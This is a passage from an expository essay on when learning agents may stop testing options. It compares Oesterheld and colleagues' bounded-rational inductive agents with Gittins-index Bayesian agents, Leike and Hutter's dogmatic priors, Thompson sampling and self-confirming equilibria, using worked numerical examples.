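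A more generous allowance of 1/(i² × √n), which also meets both demands, brings the tenth hypothesis's first test forward to around round 660. But a worthless hypothesis in second place then gets nearly 1,000 tests in a million rounds, and the agent loses nearly 500 in reward. Oesterheld says on AXRP that an agent learns faster if the right hypothesis gets money early, and more slowly if many bad ones do. The criterion doesn't settle how to balance the two, because it requires an agent to test B again without specifying whether to do so this week or in a million years.

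### Other auctions among programs

The idea of letting programs bid for control is older than this theory. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, trace it to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s and Eric Baum's "Hayek machine" of the 1990s, and place the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues in the same family. In the Hayek machine, small programs bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A program can therefore profit from an action that brings no immediate reward, if the action creates a situation in which others will pay to act. This makes the method suitable for tasks with many steps, whereas the BRIA auction rewards a hypothesis only for the current round.

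In the version that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose, the winning program pays the previous winner, and no program can bid more than its wealth. They argue that in equilibrium each program will bid what the present situation is worth, including future rewards. New programs join one at a time with some allowance, but they set aside details such as how large it should be. The size of the allowance determines whether testing ends. If a program receives it only once, it can pay for a limited number of failures, and the program gets no further test after using it up.

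On AXRP, Oesterheld sketches a different way to make his auction account for later rewards. Hypotheses would promise the total of all later rewards, with each reward counting for less the later it comes, and the agent would pay the winner gradually as those rewards arrived. He thinks this probably works but has not analysed it in detail. One difficulty is that tests can interrupt a plan. A hypothesis with a good plan for the next hundred rounds has to allow for a foolish rival winning the auction halfway through, so it must bid less than the plan would be worth uninterrupted.

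In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Su and colleagues handle testing much more simply. They run an auction among copies of one language model that differ in their written instructions. Each copy has a condition for taking part, an account, and a fixed bid. The system sets a newcomer's bid just above the highest rival bid in the first auction it enters, so the newcomer is certain to win that auction. After that, it must earn enough to cover what it pays, or it goes bankrupt and the system removes it and may replace it with an amended version.

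On a set of financial research questions, the full system answered 52.5 per cent correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 26 per cent without what Qi and colleagues call exploration, but only to 48 per cent without the auction. The larger drop is weaker evidence for testing than it may appear, because exploration here means replacing bankrupt copies with amended ones, so removing it also cuts off the supply of new ideas. The experiment supports giving newcomers a chance, but it can't show whether a copy that has already failed should get another.

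Fixed bids also differ from promises because a copy can't bid more in rounds where it expects to do well and less in others. Its account may therefore reflect the kind of rounds it happened to enter. The conditions for taking part partly make up for this, because they let a specialist stay out of auctions that don't suit it. A BRIA must always come back to a hypothesis that keeps outpromising it, but a newcomer in this system can survive only as many failures as its starting wealth will cover.

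## How the requirement excludes fixed policies

Suppose again that option A pays 0.5 in every round, and that an agent takes A every time and estimates 0.5. The agent is not a BRIA if its class of hypotheses contains "take B, and expect 1". The argument runs as follows:

1. The hypothesis promises 1 and the agent estimates 0.5, so the hypothesis outpromises the agent in every round.
2. An agent that rejects a hypothesis infinitely often covers it only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit.
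3. A record changes only in tests, and a test of this hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes B.
4. The agent never takes B, so the record stays at zero and the agent does not cover the hypothesis.

None of these steps depends on how much reward B would give. Even if B would give none, so that the agent already gets as much reward as it can, the agent still fails the requirement.

The argument also applies to learners that experiment for a while and then settle on A. If an agent takes B a thousand times, gets nothing and then returns to A for good, the record stays at −1,000. That is plenty of evidence, but the record has stopped falling.

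The promise also doesn't have to be as high as 1. The agent could stop rejecting "take B, and expect 0.51" only by estimating at least 0.51 in all but finitely many rounds, which would be an overestimate because A pays 0.5.

### When an agent may always take A

An agent that always estimates 1 can ignore B, but it avoids overestimating only if its rewards average 1 in the long run. So the agent may take A forever if no option could be better than A.

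The agent also passes if no hypothesis in its class keeps promising more than the agent does while recommending something other than A. A hypothesis that promises too much for A, such as "take A, and expect 0.6", doesn't make the agent fail, because the agent tests it in every round and its record falls by 0.1 each time.

Finally, the agent passes if, from some round on, A is the only option. Every hypothesis then recommends A, because a hypothesis has to recommend an option that is on offer. It isn't enough for B to be missing now and then. Suppose B is missing in every other round. The hypothesis "take B if possible, and always expect 1" recommends A in those rounds, so the agent tests it there, and its record falls without the agent ever taking B. But the class may also contain a hypothesis that promises 1 when B is on offer and 0 when it isn't. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that testing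 a promise of 0 never helps an agent cover a hypothesis, because rewards are never negative and so the record can't fall. The agent therefore does not cover this second hypothesis.

### Tests on a timetable

A fixed policy can include tests. For example, an agent might take B in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, take A in all other rounds, and always estimate 0.5, whatever rewards it gets. If B's reward is always 0, the record of "take B, and expect 1" falls by 1 with each test, so the agent covers that hypothesis. If the only other hypothesis in its class is "take A, and expect 0.5", the agent is a BRIA.

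A fixed timetable fails once the class contains a hypothesis with that timetable built in, because the agent never follows that hypothesis's recommendations. The hypothesis recommends B and promises 1, except in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when it recommends A and promises 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this trick to prove a theorem. For any agent that is a computer program, they describe a hypothesis that runs a copy of the agent to compute its next choice. If there are at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, the hypothesis recommends an option the agent won't take and promises 1. In all other rounds it promises 0. The agent never tests a promise of 1, so the hypothesis's record can't fall below zero.

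Naming a different option takes little extra computation, so if the agent runs within some time limit, this hypothesis does too. So no agent that runs within the limit can be a BRIA for the class of all hypotheses that do. The theorem assumes infinitely many rounds in which the agent has at least two options and estimates less than 1. Under the same assumption, no computable agent can be a BRIA for the class of all computable hypotheses.

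The auction is also a fixed program, although its choices vary with experience. The theorem does not exclude it, because it takes slightly more time than the limit allows. The limit restricts only how fast running time grows, so a limit of t² allows programs that take 5t² steps in round t, or 1,000t², or any other fixed multiple. As the auction admits more hypotheses, including ever slower ones, its own running time eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of t². The excess can grow very slowly. A factor of log log t, which Filan mentions on AXRP, is still only about 2.6 in round one million. But that is enough to put a hypothesis that copied the auction over the limit, and so outside the class.

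The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a simple version about predicting a series of zeros and ones. Suppose someone claims to have a computable method that eventually learns every computable pattern. In each round, we calculate the probability the method gives each digit and write down one with a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting series is computable, but the method never learns it. A weighted average of all computable methods does learn every computable pattern, but is not itself computable.

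Putnam's method predicts badly on the series constructed against it. But an agent may lose nothing by ignoring the hypothesis constructed against it, because that hypothesis's recommendations may be bad.

### Taking A almost always

The requirement does allow an agent to take A in a share of rounds that approaches 1, like the auction agent that took B only seven times in a million rounds. For many purposes this hardly differs from always taking A, but the difference could matter a great deal for a commitment that loses its value the first time the agent breaks it.

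The agent can take A almost every time only if B is no better. If B gave a reward of 0.7, each test would raise the record of the hypothesis "take B, and expect 0.6" by 0.1, and the agent could not keep rejecting that hypothesis.

### Being right by luck

If B gives no reward, an agent that always takes A earns 500,000 in a million rounds, and the auction agent earns 3.5 less. It may seem odd that the auction agent meets the requirement of a theory about earning reward, while the agent that earned more does not.

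Oesterheld and colleagues want an agent to have "some reason to reject" a hypothesis that keeps promising more. An agent that always takes A may be right about B, but it has no results from B to give it such a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), following the philosopher Kevin Kelly, similarly compares a fixed bias in inquiry to a stopped watch, which may happen to show the right time but is not a reliable way to tell it. Formal learning theorists therefore judge a method by how it would do in every world that the inquirer's assumptions allow.

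One of its standard examples is an ornithologist who wonders whether all ravens are black. After seeing one black raven, she says yes and sticks to this answer unless she sees a raven of another colour. She ends up with the right answer about whatever ravens she observes, and she goes on seeing ravens whatever she believes. An agent that settles on A after a few good results may seem to be using the same method, but it no longer sees any result that could show B to be better.

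This is a good reply to the objection, but the criterion does not fully support it. The criterion applies only to the actual series of choices, estimates and rewards, not to what the agent would have done if the rewards had been different. An agent could simulate the auction on the assumption that A yields 0.5 and B yields nothing, copy the simulated choices and estimates, and ignore the rewards it really gets. This is a fixed policy. If the assumption is true, the agent does exactly what the auction agent would do, so it is a BRIA for the same class. But it would still take A almost always if B yielded 1, so it too is right only by luck.

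The obvious fix is to require an agent to satisfy the criterion whatever rewards the options give, as the auction does. Then no fixed policy passes, even if the class contains only "take A, and expect 1" and "take B, and expect 1". If A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, the agent must take A in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the rewards are swapped, it must take B that often. A fixed policy makes the same choices in both cases, so it fails in at least one.

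I think this version expresses the reply better because it requires an agent to respond to its test results, not just to run tests. But it won't persuade someone who judges agents only by the reward they get in the actual world.

### A million rounds of taking A

The criterion's two conditions concern only the limit, so an agent can take A for a million rounds, then switch to the auction, and still satisfy the criterion. Its million rejections of the advice to take B don't count against it because they are finite, and any early overestimates matter less and less to the average. No finite series of choices, however foolish, can show that an agent violates the criterion.

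Philosophers have long made the same complaint about theories that require only that an inquirer eventually reach the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Wesley Salmon's objection that this aim allows any crazy behaviour in the short run.

Oesterheld and colleagues say that no general theory can tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on an unproven mathematical conjecture. They accept this limitation and require only that the agent learn.

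One can also treat success in the limit as a minimum and ask for more where possible. In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Hanti Lin (2024) starts from the demand that an inquirer have some guarantee at least when the evidence is arbitrarily large. The best guarantee is of getting exactly the true answer. If that isn't possible, the inquirer should seek a high chance of getting it, and failing that, a high chance of getting close. But all three standards concern what happens as evidence accumulates, so none of them would rule out a million wasted rounds.

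If we want to change our minds as seldom as possible, as well as reach the truth eventually, that can constrain what we predict in the short run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about emeralds, which are either all green or green up to some date and blue afterwards. Someone who has seen only green ones could predict that they will turn blue next week, and still reach the truth eventually. But if next week's emeralds are green, she has to change her mind, and if blue ones turn up after that, she may have to change it again. Someone who predicts that all emeralds are green will change her mind at most once. Under this aim, that is the only prediction we may make while every emerald seen so far is green, though we may also make none.

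An agent that tests advice would naturally also aim to learn quickly without losing much reward to tests. How well the auction agent does this depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much the other hypotheses get. Oesterheld adds on AXRP that bad luck can cause further delay when rewards depend on chance.

The proof that the auction works lets us put numbers on this trade-off. Suppose B always pays 1 and the list includes "take B, and expect 1". This hypothesis never loses money. Once its allowances add up to 1, it can bid 1 in every round, so the agent's estimate is 1 from then on. Since the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, it loses at most the number of rounds before that point plus that allowance, compared with taking B from the start. For a million rounds, this gives:

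| Allowance in round n for place i | Place of the right hypothesis | Rounds before it can always bid 1 | Total allowance | Most the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 2nd | 31 | 24 | 55 |
| 1/(n × i²) | 10th | about 10^43 | 24 | no useful limit |
| 1/(i² × √n) | 2nd | 7 | 3,288 | 3,295 |
| 1/(i² × √n) | 10th | about 2,570 | 3,288 | about 5,860 |

An agent that always takes A would lose 500,000. So a particular auction agent can have a useful guarantee for a finite run, but the criterion doesn't require one. To fault an agent for taking A for a million rounds, we would have to add a standard of speed. The best standard is hard to name because neither allowance in the table does better in both cases.

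Prediction is easier in this respect. Sterkenburg measures a predictor's loss by how little probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit, 1/4 means two, and so on. If an average of many predictors starts by giving one of them a weight of 1/100, its total loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than 7 bits, on any series of digits. Each new digit allows us to score every predictor, whatever the average predicted, so we don't have to delay testing some of them, as we do with hypotheses in the auction.

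### Which hypotheses belong in the class

Whether the requirement excludes a fixed policy therefore depends on the class of hypotheses, which Oesterheld and colleagues leave open. It could be all computer programs of up to 8 megabytes, for instance, or all neural networks of a certain kind. An agent that doesn't consider "take B, and expect 1" can always take A and still meet the criterion, just as a Bayesian agent may keep taking A because its prior gives B too little chance of being better. An agent must test only the hypotheses that it considers and that keep promising more than it expects.

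This hypothesis always gives the same option and the same number, so it is about as short and fast as a program can be. A class that limits only the size or running time of its hypotheses will almost certainly contain it. To exclude it, an agent has to single it out for what it recommends, and we can then ask what reason the agent has. But a class limited only by size or running time will also contain "take C, and expect 1" for every other option C that is always available, however absurd. Unless the agent comes to estimate 1, it must keep testing all of these as well.

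Admitting every computable hypothesis would not solve the problem, because no computable agent could then satisfy the criterion. The auction needs a class that some program can list, and Sterkenburg explains that no program lists all computable functions and nothing else. So there is also some advice that the auction agent never tests. For example, a program slightly slower than the auction could compute which option the auction is about to take and recommend another. Sterkenburg describes a similar limit on learning methods in general, since each relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

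Still, it matters a lot which advice an agent ignores. The auction agent can cover all advice that a program can compute within a given time, while an agent that always takes A ignores a suggestion anyone could make in one sentence.

An agent doesn't need to have thought of every hypothesis at the start. *Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021) examines an "open-minded" form of Bayesian reasoning that can take in new hypotheses as people propose them. The auction can do this too, because a hypothesis that joins in round 1,000 misses the earlier allowances, but the remaining ones still have an infinite total. So an agent that had never thought of B would not be at fault for always taking A. But if an adviser then recommends B, and the agent adds this advice to its list, it can no longer satisfy the criterion by taking A forever, unless A gives the highest possible reward.

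## When a Bayesian agent may stop testing

On the Bayesian view, an agent may stop testing an option once it expects to lose more than it gains from another test, even if it thinks that option could be better than the one it takes.

### Free evidence and costly tests

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard argument for gathering evidence in 1967. He proved that an agent that maximises its expected reward never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses.

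Suppose A yields a reward of 0.6 in every round. The agent assigns a 30 per cent chance to B always yielding 1 and a 70 per cent chance to B always yielding nothing. If the agent has to choose at once, it takes A and gets 0.6. If it can first look up what B yields, it takes B when B yields 1 and A otherwise, for an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The idea of the proof is that the agent could always ignore the evidence and choose as it would have done anyway. Choosing the best option separately for each possible piece of evidence must be at least as good on average. If e is the evidence and u(a) is the reward from option a, then

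E[ max over a of E(u(a) | e) ] ≥ max over a of E[u(a)].

In a bandit problem, though, the agent can learn B's reward only by taking B. In the example, it gives up 0.6 for an expected 0.3, so the test means an expected loss of 0.3. Good's theorem doesn't show that the agent should accept this loss, because the theorem is about evidence that can be had without one. The same calculation gives a benefit of 0.12 in each later round. The agent should therefore take B if three rounds remain after the test, when the total benefit is 0.36, but not if only two remain, when it is 0.24.

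If the rounds never end, the agent must weigh later rewards against earlier ones. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, each round of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. The discount may reflect impatience, or a 10 per cent chance after each round that the problem ends. A reward of 0.6 in every round is then worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6.

### The Gittins index

If B's payoff is partly random, the value of the first test depends on what the agent will do after every possible series of results. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, point out that the computation needed to find the best policy this way generally grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With two options and two possible results for each, there are more than a trillion possible sequences of choices and results over 20 rounds.

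In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins simplified bandit problems by assigning each option a number, now called its *Gittins index*, that depends only on that option's own results. He proved that if the rounds never end and the discount factor is constant, the agent does best by always choosing the option with the highest index.

The index of B is the sure payment per round at which the agent is indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying B now, with the freedom to switch to the payment at any time. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes it as the highest price worth paying to keep playing. The index of an uncertain option is higher than its expected reward in the next round, because the agent can stay with the option if it does well and leave if it does badly.

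Now suppose that B pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and that the agent initially considers all values of that probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. *The Gittins Index* (2025) treats this as a problem about coins with unknown chances of heads, and notes that the index is not trivial to compute even in this case. The values below are rounded from Gittins's published tables for a discount factor of 0.9.

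| Results from B so far | Chance of success next time | Index of B | Choice if A pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.703 | B |
| 1 failure | 0.33 | 0.500 | A for ever |
| 1 success | 0.67 | 0.800 | B |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.50 | 0.635 | B |
| 1 success, 2 failures | 0.40 | 0.516 | A for ever |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0.50 | 0.601 | B |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | 0.50 | 0.581 | A for ever |

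The agent expects 0.5 from B and would get 0.6 from A, so testing B once means giving up 0.1 in expected immediate reward. What it may learn is worth about 0.49, so it takes B. If B fails, a second test would mean giving up 0.27, and what the agent may learn from it is worth only about 0.03, so the agent goes back to A. It learns nothing about B by taking A, so the index of B remains 0.500 and the agent faces the same choice in every later round, taking A each time.

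After one failure, the agent still gives a 16 per cent chance that B succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time, so it isn't convinced that B is worse. But at this discount factor, that chance is too small to justify another test.

If B's true rate is 0.8, it fails on the first try with probability 0.2, and the agent then receives 0.6 per round forever when it could have averaged 0.8. Other early bad runs, such as one success followed by two failures, raise the total chance of this mistake to more than a quarter. Over a million rounds, the mistake reduces the total reward by about 200,000. With the agent's discounting, the loss is only 1.8, because the rounds after the first 22 carry less than a tenth of the total weight.

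The table also shows that learning becomes less valuable as evidence comes in. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the chance of success next time is always 0.5, but the index falls from 0.703 to 0.581 because the agent has less left to learn. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* similarly proves that when rewards follow a bell curve, greater uncertainty about their average never lowers the index.

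A more patient agent gives B more chances. With a discount factor of 0.99, the index is still 0.70 after one failure and falls to 0.57 after two, so this agent would give up on B if its first two trials failed. If B's true rate is 0.8, the probability of this is 0.04. But for any discount factor below 1, some finite run of failures would end the tests.

Gittins's theorem assumes infinitely many rounds and a constant discount factor. If the agent knows which round will be the last, following the index is not always optimal. However, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) found almost no difference between the index strategy and the optimal one in simulations with two options and few rounds.

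An agent can thus fully meet the Bayesian standard and still fail the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues, because it settles on A permanently while the hypothesis "take B, and expect 0.7" still predicts a higher reward.

### Shops that settle on the wrong price

Economists found the same pattern in how shops set prices. Suppose a shop knows that every customer will pay 60 cents for an item, but not how many would pay a dollar. This is the problem of A and B with rewards in dollars. If 80 per cent of customers would pay a dollar, the shop should charge a dollar. But if the first customer refuses to pay a dollar, a shop that discounts future revenue by 10 per cent per customer will go back to 60 cents and stay there.

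Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied sellers of this kind. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that a seller who chooses among a finite number of prices and experiments optimally may never learn how customers respond to those prices.

Identical shops can therefore settle on different prices. If a hundred shops faced the problem above, with 80 per cent of customers willing to pay a dollar, we would expect more than 25 of them to end up charging 60 cents and the others to keep charging a dollar. The two groups would have the same costs and the same mix of customers, and would differ only in how their first few customers happened to respond.

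The danger is smaller with more realistic numbers. A shop with hundreds of customers a week would value profit from the next customer almost as much as profit from the current one. It would try the higher price many more times before giving up, so the mistake would be much rarer, though still possible.

Harrison and colleagues describe a seller who stops learning while still uncertain about demand. At price p, the share of customers who buy is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas equal one half, so sales and refusals at that price give no evidence about which formula is true.

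Suppose the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3. The price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer is then exactly 1. The seller charges 1, learns nothing, and charges 1 again. The best price is about 0.78 or 1.33, depending on which formula is true, so the seller permanently loses 8 or 6 per cent of the possible revenue. This seller considers only the next sale, but Harrison and colleagues report that in 1984 the economist Andrew McLennan found cases where a seller who plans ahead can get stuck in the same way.

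In this example, the seller can test the two formulas by charging 0.9, which gives up only 1 per cent of expected revenue. At that price, customers buy 59 per cent of the time under one formula and 53 per cent under the other. Harrison and colleagues prove that under two variants of the short-sighted policy, the seller eventually learns the truth and the total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many customers come. The agent with options A and B has no such small test.

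### Priors that prevent every test

The agents discussed so far had at least some chance to learn about the other option. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a prior can keep a Bayesian agent from ever testing anything.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate (in a slightly extended sense), and chooses the actions that maximise its expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, since it needs unlimited computation. An environment may react to everything the agent has done so far, so a single choice can affect all later rewards.

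Suppose we want AIXI to take A for ever, and that A pays 0.5. We can build a prior for this as follows:

1. Start with any ordinary prior that gives every such environment some probability.
2. Add an environment that behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent takes A. If the agent ever takes anything else, it receives nothing from then on. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Give the added environment a probability of 10/11, and the ordinary prior the other 1/11.

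If the agent takes A, it expects about 0.5 per round, because both parts of the prior predict the same rewards from A. If it takes B, it expects to get nothing with probability 10/11. Even if B led to a reward of 1 in every later round with the remaining probability of 1/11, that would be worth only about 0.09 per round. The agent therefore takes A, and because the results from A never change the two probabilities, its reason to avoid B never weakens.

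The general theorem applies to any policy that a program can compute, not just to fixed ones. For any such policy and any ε above zero, there is a prior under which following the policy is the only optimal choice, as long as the agent expects a reward of more than ε from it. This expected reward is an average of future rewards, weighted by the discount factor and calculated with the ordinary prior. In our example, ε is 0.1. An agent that expects less than ε from the policy has little to lose by trying something else, and may do so.

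The condition allows very poor policies. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, but follows a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. In this task, the threat would not work on a myopic agent, which cares only about the present round.

These *dogmatic priors*, as Leike and Hutter call them, do not rule out the truth. In our example, each ordinary environment keeps 1/11 of its former probability. This would hardly matter to someone who only makes predictions, because it would add at most 3.5 bits to their total loss over any number of rounds, by the measure that Sterkenburg uses. But an agent that has to choose can lose half of the available reward in every round because of the same change. The agent learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but a false belief about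 B can survive because the agent never tests it, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A less peculiar prior would not entirely solve the problem either. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) presents a result by Laurent Orseau, which Orseau calls the "good enough effect", that holds for any prior that gives some probability to every computable environment.

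Suppose that A gives a reward of 1/2 per round, and that exploring means giving up this reward for a long stretch of rounds and getting nothing in return. The stretches grow longer over time, so that each one means losing nearly all the reward the agent still cares about. At some point a Bayesian agent will decide that A is good enough and stop exploring. But there is another environment that is identical up to that point, and in which exploring then begins to lead to a reward of 1 per round. The agent will never discover this, and will get only half of the available reward from then on. This example requires an environment that changes, whereas the agent with the Gittins index can make a permanent mistake even if B's success rate stays the same.

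### Doing well in every environment

Since so much depends on the prior, we might look for a standard defined without it. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two. Both compare the discounted future reward under the agent's policy with the best possible from the agent's current position. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the difference goes to zero in every environment in some class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the difference averaged over time goes to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

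In the class of all computable environments, Bayesian agents fail even the weak standard, because of the good enough effect. But no agent can meet the strong standard without randomising. In Lattimore and Hutter's proof, one environment gives a reward of 1/2 for A and nothing for B. To meet the standard there, an agent must, after some point, never again take B for a long unbroken stretch. A second environment looks the same to this agent, but in it B begins to give a reward of 1 once the agent has taken it for such a stretch. The agent never does so, and gets at most 1/2 per round when taking B throughout would be worth at least 3/4.

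No computable policy of this kind can meet the weak standard either, because another program could predict the policy's choices and always reward the other option. Some incomputable policies do meet it for some kinds of discounting, including a constant discount factor. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an incomputable agent that meets even the strong standard if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

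Oesterheld and colleagues set a more modest standard, which a computer program can meet, and a test in their theory lasts a single round. Leike explains that an asymptotically optimal agent must repeatedly explore for long stretches, because the benefit of an option may appear only after many rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 rounds of a plan carry about 90 per cent of the total weight the agent gives to rewards, so one proper test of a plan might take 22 rounds.

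Asymptotic optimality also has the odd consequence that an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from there would be better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes this point and proves that asymptotically optimal agents will eventually be destroyed or disabled if their environment is dangerous enough.

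### Acting on a hypothesis drawn at random

*Thompson sampling* uses a prior but never quite stops testing. As Ortega and Braun recount, Thompson proposed it in 1933 for comparing two drugs. If the results so far give one drug a probability P of being the better one, doctors should give it to a share P of the next patients and the other drug to the rest. This way, a few unlucky results can't permanently deprive patients of the better drug.

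In the general form of Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, with the probability it currently assigns to that hypothesis. (Here a hypothesis is a description of the environment, not an adviser.) The agent then does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true, and uses the result to update its probabilities.

Suppose A's rate is again 0.6, and all rates for B are equally likely. Each round, the agent draws a rate for B and takes B if that rate is above 0.6. The probability of this is 0.4 at the start, 0.16 after one failure, and 0.064 after two. The agent therefore waits about six rounds on average to take B again after one failure, and about 16 after two. If B's true rate is 0.8, the agent will eventually learn from these later tests that B is better and take it almost always. If B never succeeds, the agent will take it roughly 15 times in a million rounds and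 lose about 9 in reward, while the Gittins agent would take it once and lose 0.6.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the method also works in environments that react to the agent's choices, if the agent follows each sampled hypothesis for long enough before drawing another. The expected difference between the agent's future reward and the best possible future reward then goes to zero. This standard differs from both of Lattimore and Hutter's because it allows large mistakes forever if their probability goes to zero.

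Leike gives an intuitive explanation. If the agent draws an overly optimistic hypothesis and acts on it, it gets less reward than the hypothesis predicted, which counts against the hypothesis. An overly pessimistic hypothesis may survive as long as the agent acts on it, because the agent then avoids the choices that would prove it wrong. But sometimes the agent draws a hypothesis close to the truth, acts on that instead, and gets more reward than the pessimistic hypothesis predicted.

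This testing can be wasteful. In an example adapted from Leike, one option always gives a reward of 0.99. Exactly one of 100 other options gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Under any hypothesis the Thompson agent draws, one of the 100 is the best option, so the agent tries them until it finds the right one. That takes about 50 rounds and loses about 50 in reward. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the certain 0.99 and loses only 1 in the first 100 rounds.

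Over a million rounds, though, the Bayesian agent loses 10,000, while the Thompson agent still loses only about 50. The Bayesian agent loses more because of its discount factor. A Bayesian agent that gave equal weight to all million rounds would also search for the best option.

### Bad luck or a fault in the agent

Suppose a hundred agents use the Gittins index, each with its own B, and the true rates of the Bs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. B fails on the first try for about 50 of them. B is worse than A for about 42 of these agents and better for about 8. Those 8 have made a permanent mistake through bad luck, since they couldn't know that they were among the 8. If all 50 tried B again, they would together give up about 13 in reward and could expect to gain less than 2, so the policy was still the best one for the 8 agents.

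Giving up on B was best given how little the discounting agent cared about later rewards. An agent that gave equal weight to a million rounds would see the same 16 per cent chance that B is better and value it at about 21,000, far more than the reward it would lose by running many further tests. Someone who criticises the discounting agent for giving up on B may simply care more about later rounds than the agent does. Leike notes a tension between discounting, which favours the present, and asymptotic standards, which ignore any finite number of rounds.

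Bad luck doesn't explain the dogmatic agent's mistake, because the agent takes A in every environment where A gives a reward of 0.5, whatever B gives. Any fault is in its prior. But the theory of expected reward only requires an agent to choose well given its probabilities, and the dogmatic agent does that. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can't be an objective standard of intelligence, because its behaviour depends too much on the prior.

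Leike and Hutter prove that, in the class of all computable environments, no policy can be replaced by one that never does worse and sometimes does better. Wherever the two policies first differ, some environment rewards the original forever and gives the replacement nothing. A critic of the dogmatic agent therefore has to argue that the hell it expects is improbable.

That is often easy to argue, but not always. Someone who has never touched a high-voltage line, and won't because he expects it to kill him, has beliefs of the same form as the dogmatic agent's, and he is right. But he has evidence from other people or from physics, which the dogmatic agent lacks.

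An agent using Thompson sampling makes no such distinction. With the dogmatic prior from our example, it would draw an ordinary environment about once in every 11 draws, and if B looked better there, it would take B. If B yields a reward of 1, the agent learns that the threat is false and no longer avoids B because of its prior. If the threat is real, the agent loses everything by taking an action that it believed had a 10/11 chance of causing that loss.

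## False beliefs that are never put to the test

The fear that keeps Leike and Hutter's agent away from B is a *self-confirming* belief, one that leads to choices whose results never contradict it, even if it is false. A man who never eats oysters because he is sure he dislikes them also has such a belief, though trying one might change his mind.

A *self-fulfilling* belief is different, because acting on it makes it true. The philosopher William James imagined a climber who can escape a bad position only by a dangerous leap. If he is confident, he jumps well and lands safely, and if he doubts himself, he hesitates and falls. Either way, his belief turns out to be right. Jumping would not show the doubting climber that he was mistaken, because his doubt would make him fall.

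A *dogmatic* belief is one that a person keeps despite the evidence. If the man eats a dozen oysters, enjoys them all, and decides that they can't have been real oysters, further tests are unlikely to help. A Bayesian agent is dogmatic if it gives some possibility a probability of exactly zero. Bayes's rule multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

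The "dogmatic priors" of Leike and Hutter are not dogmatic in this sense, because their agent would stop expecting B to be bad as soon as it took B and received a reward.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

When people's choices affect one another, each person may have self-confirming beliefs about the others. In game theory, a player's *strategy* is a plan for what to do at every point where it could be their turn. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Players who learn only from experience may have no way to know what others would do in those situations. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a weaker concept that does not require this knowledge.

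A draft by the same two economists, *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005), gives the definition in a convenient form. The players are in a self-confirming equilibrium if, for each player and each strategy s that this player uses with positive probability, there is a belief about the other players such that

- s is a best response to that belief, and
- the belief is correct about every move by others that has a positive chance of coming up when the player uses s.

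A Nash equilibrium requires the belief to be correct about all moves, whether or not they come up. The definition allows a separate belief for each strategy because many people may take the same role, and different experiences may lead them to act differently.

Suppose Ann and Bob have inherited a house and share the income from it. Ann first decides whether to sue for the whole house. If she doesn't, Bob decides whether to sue. If either sues, a judge gives the house to one of them. The judge receives the same file whoever sued, and has no stake in the result.

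| What happens | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sues | 1 | 1 |
| One of them sues and the judge favours Ann | 3 | 0 |
| One of them sues and the judge favours Bob | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Ann is sure that the judge would favour Bob, and Bob is sure that the judge would favour Ann. Both expect to get nothing by suing, so neither sues. At least one of them is wrong about the judge. But each can observe only that the other doesn't sue, which both expected.

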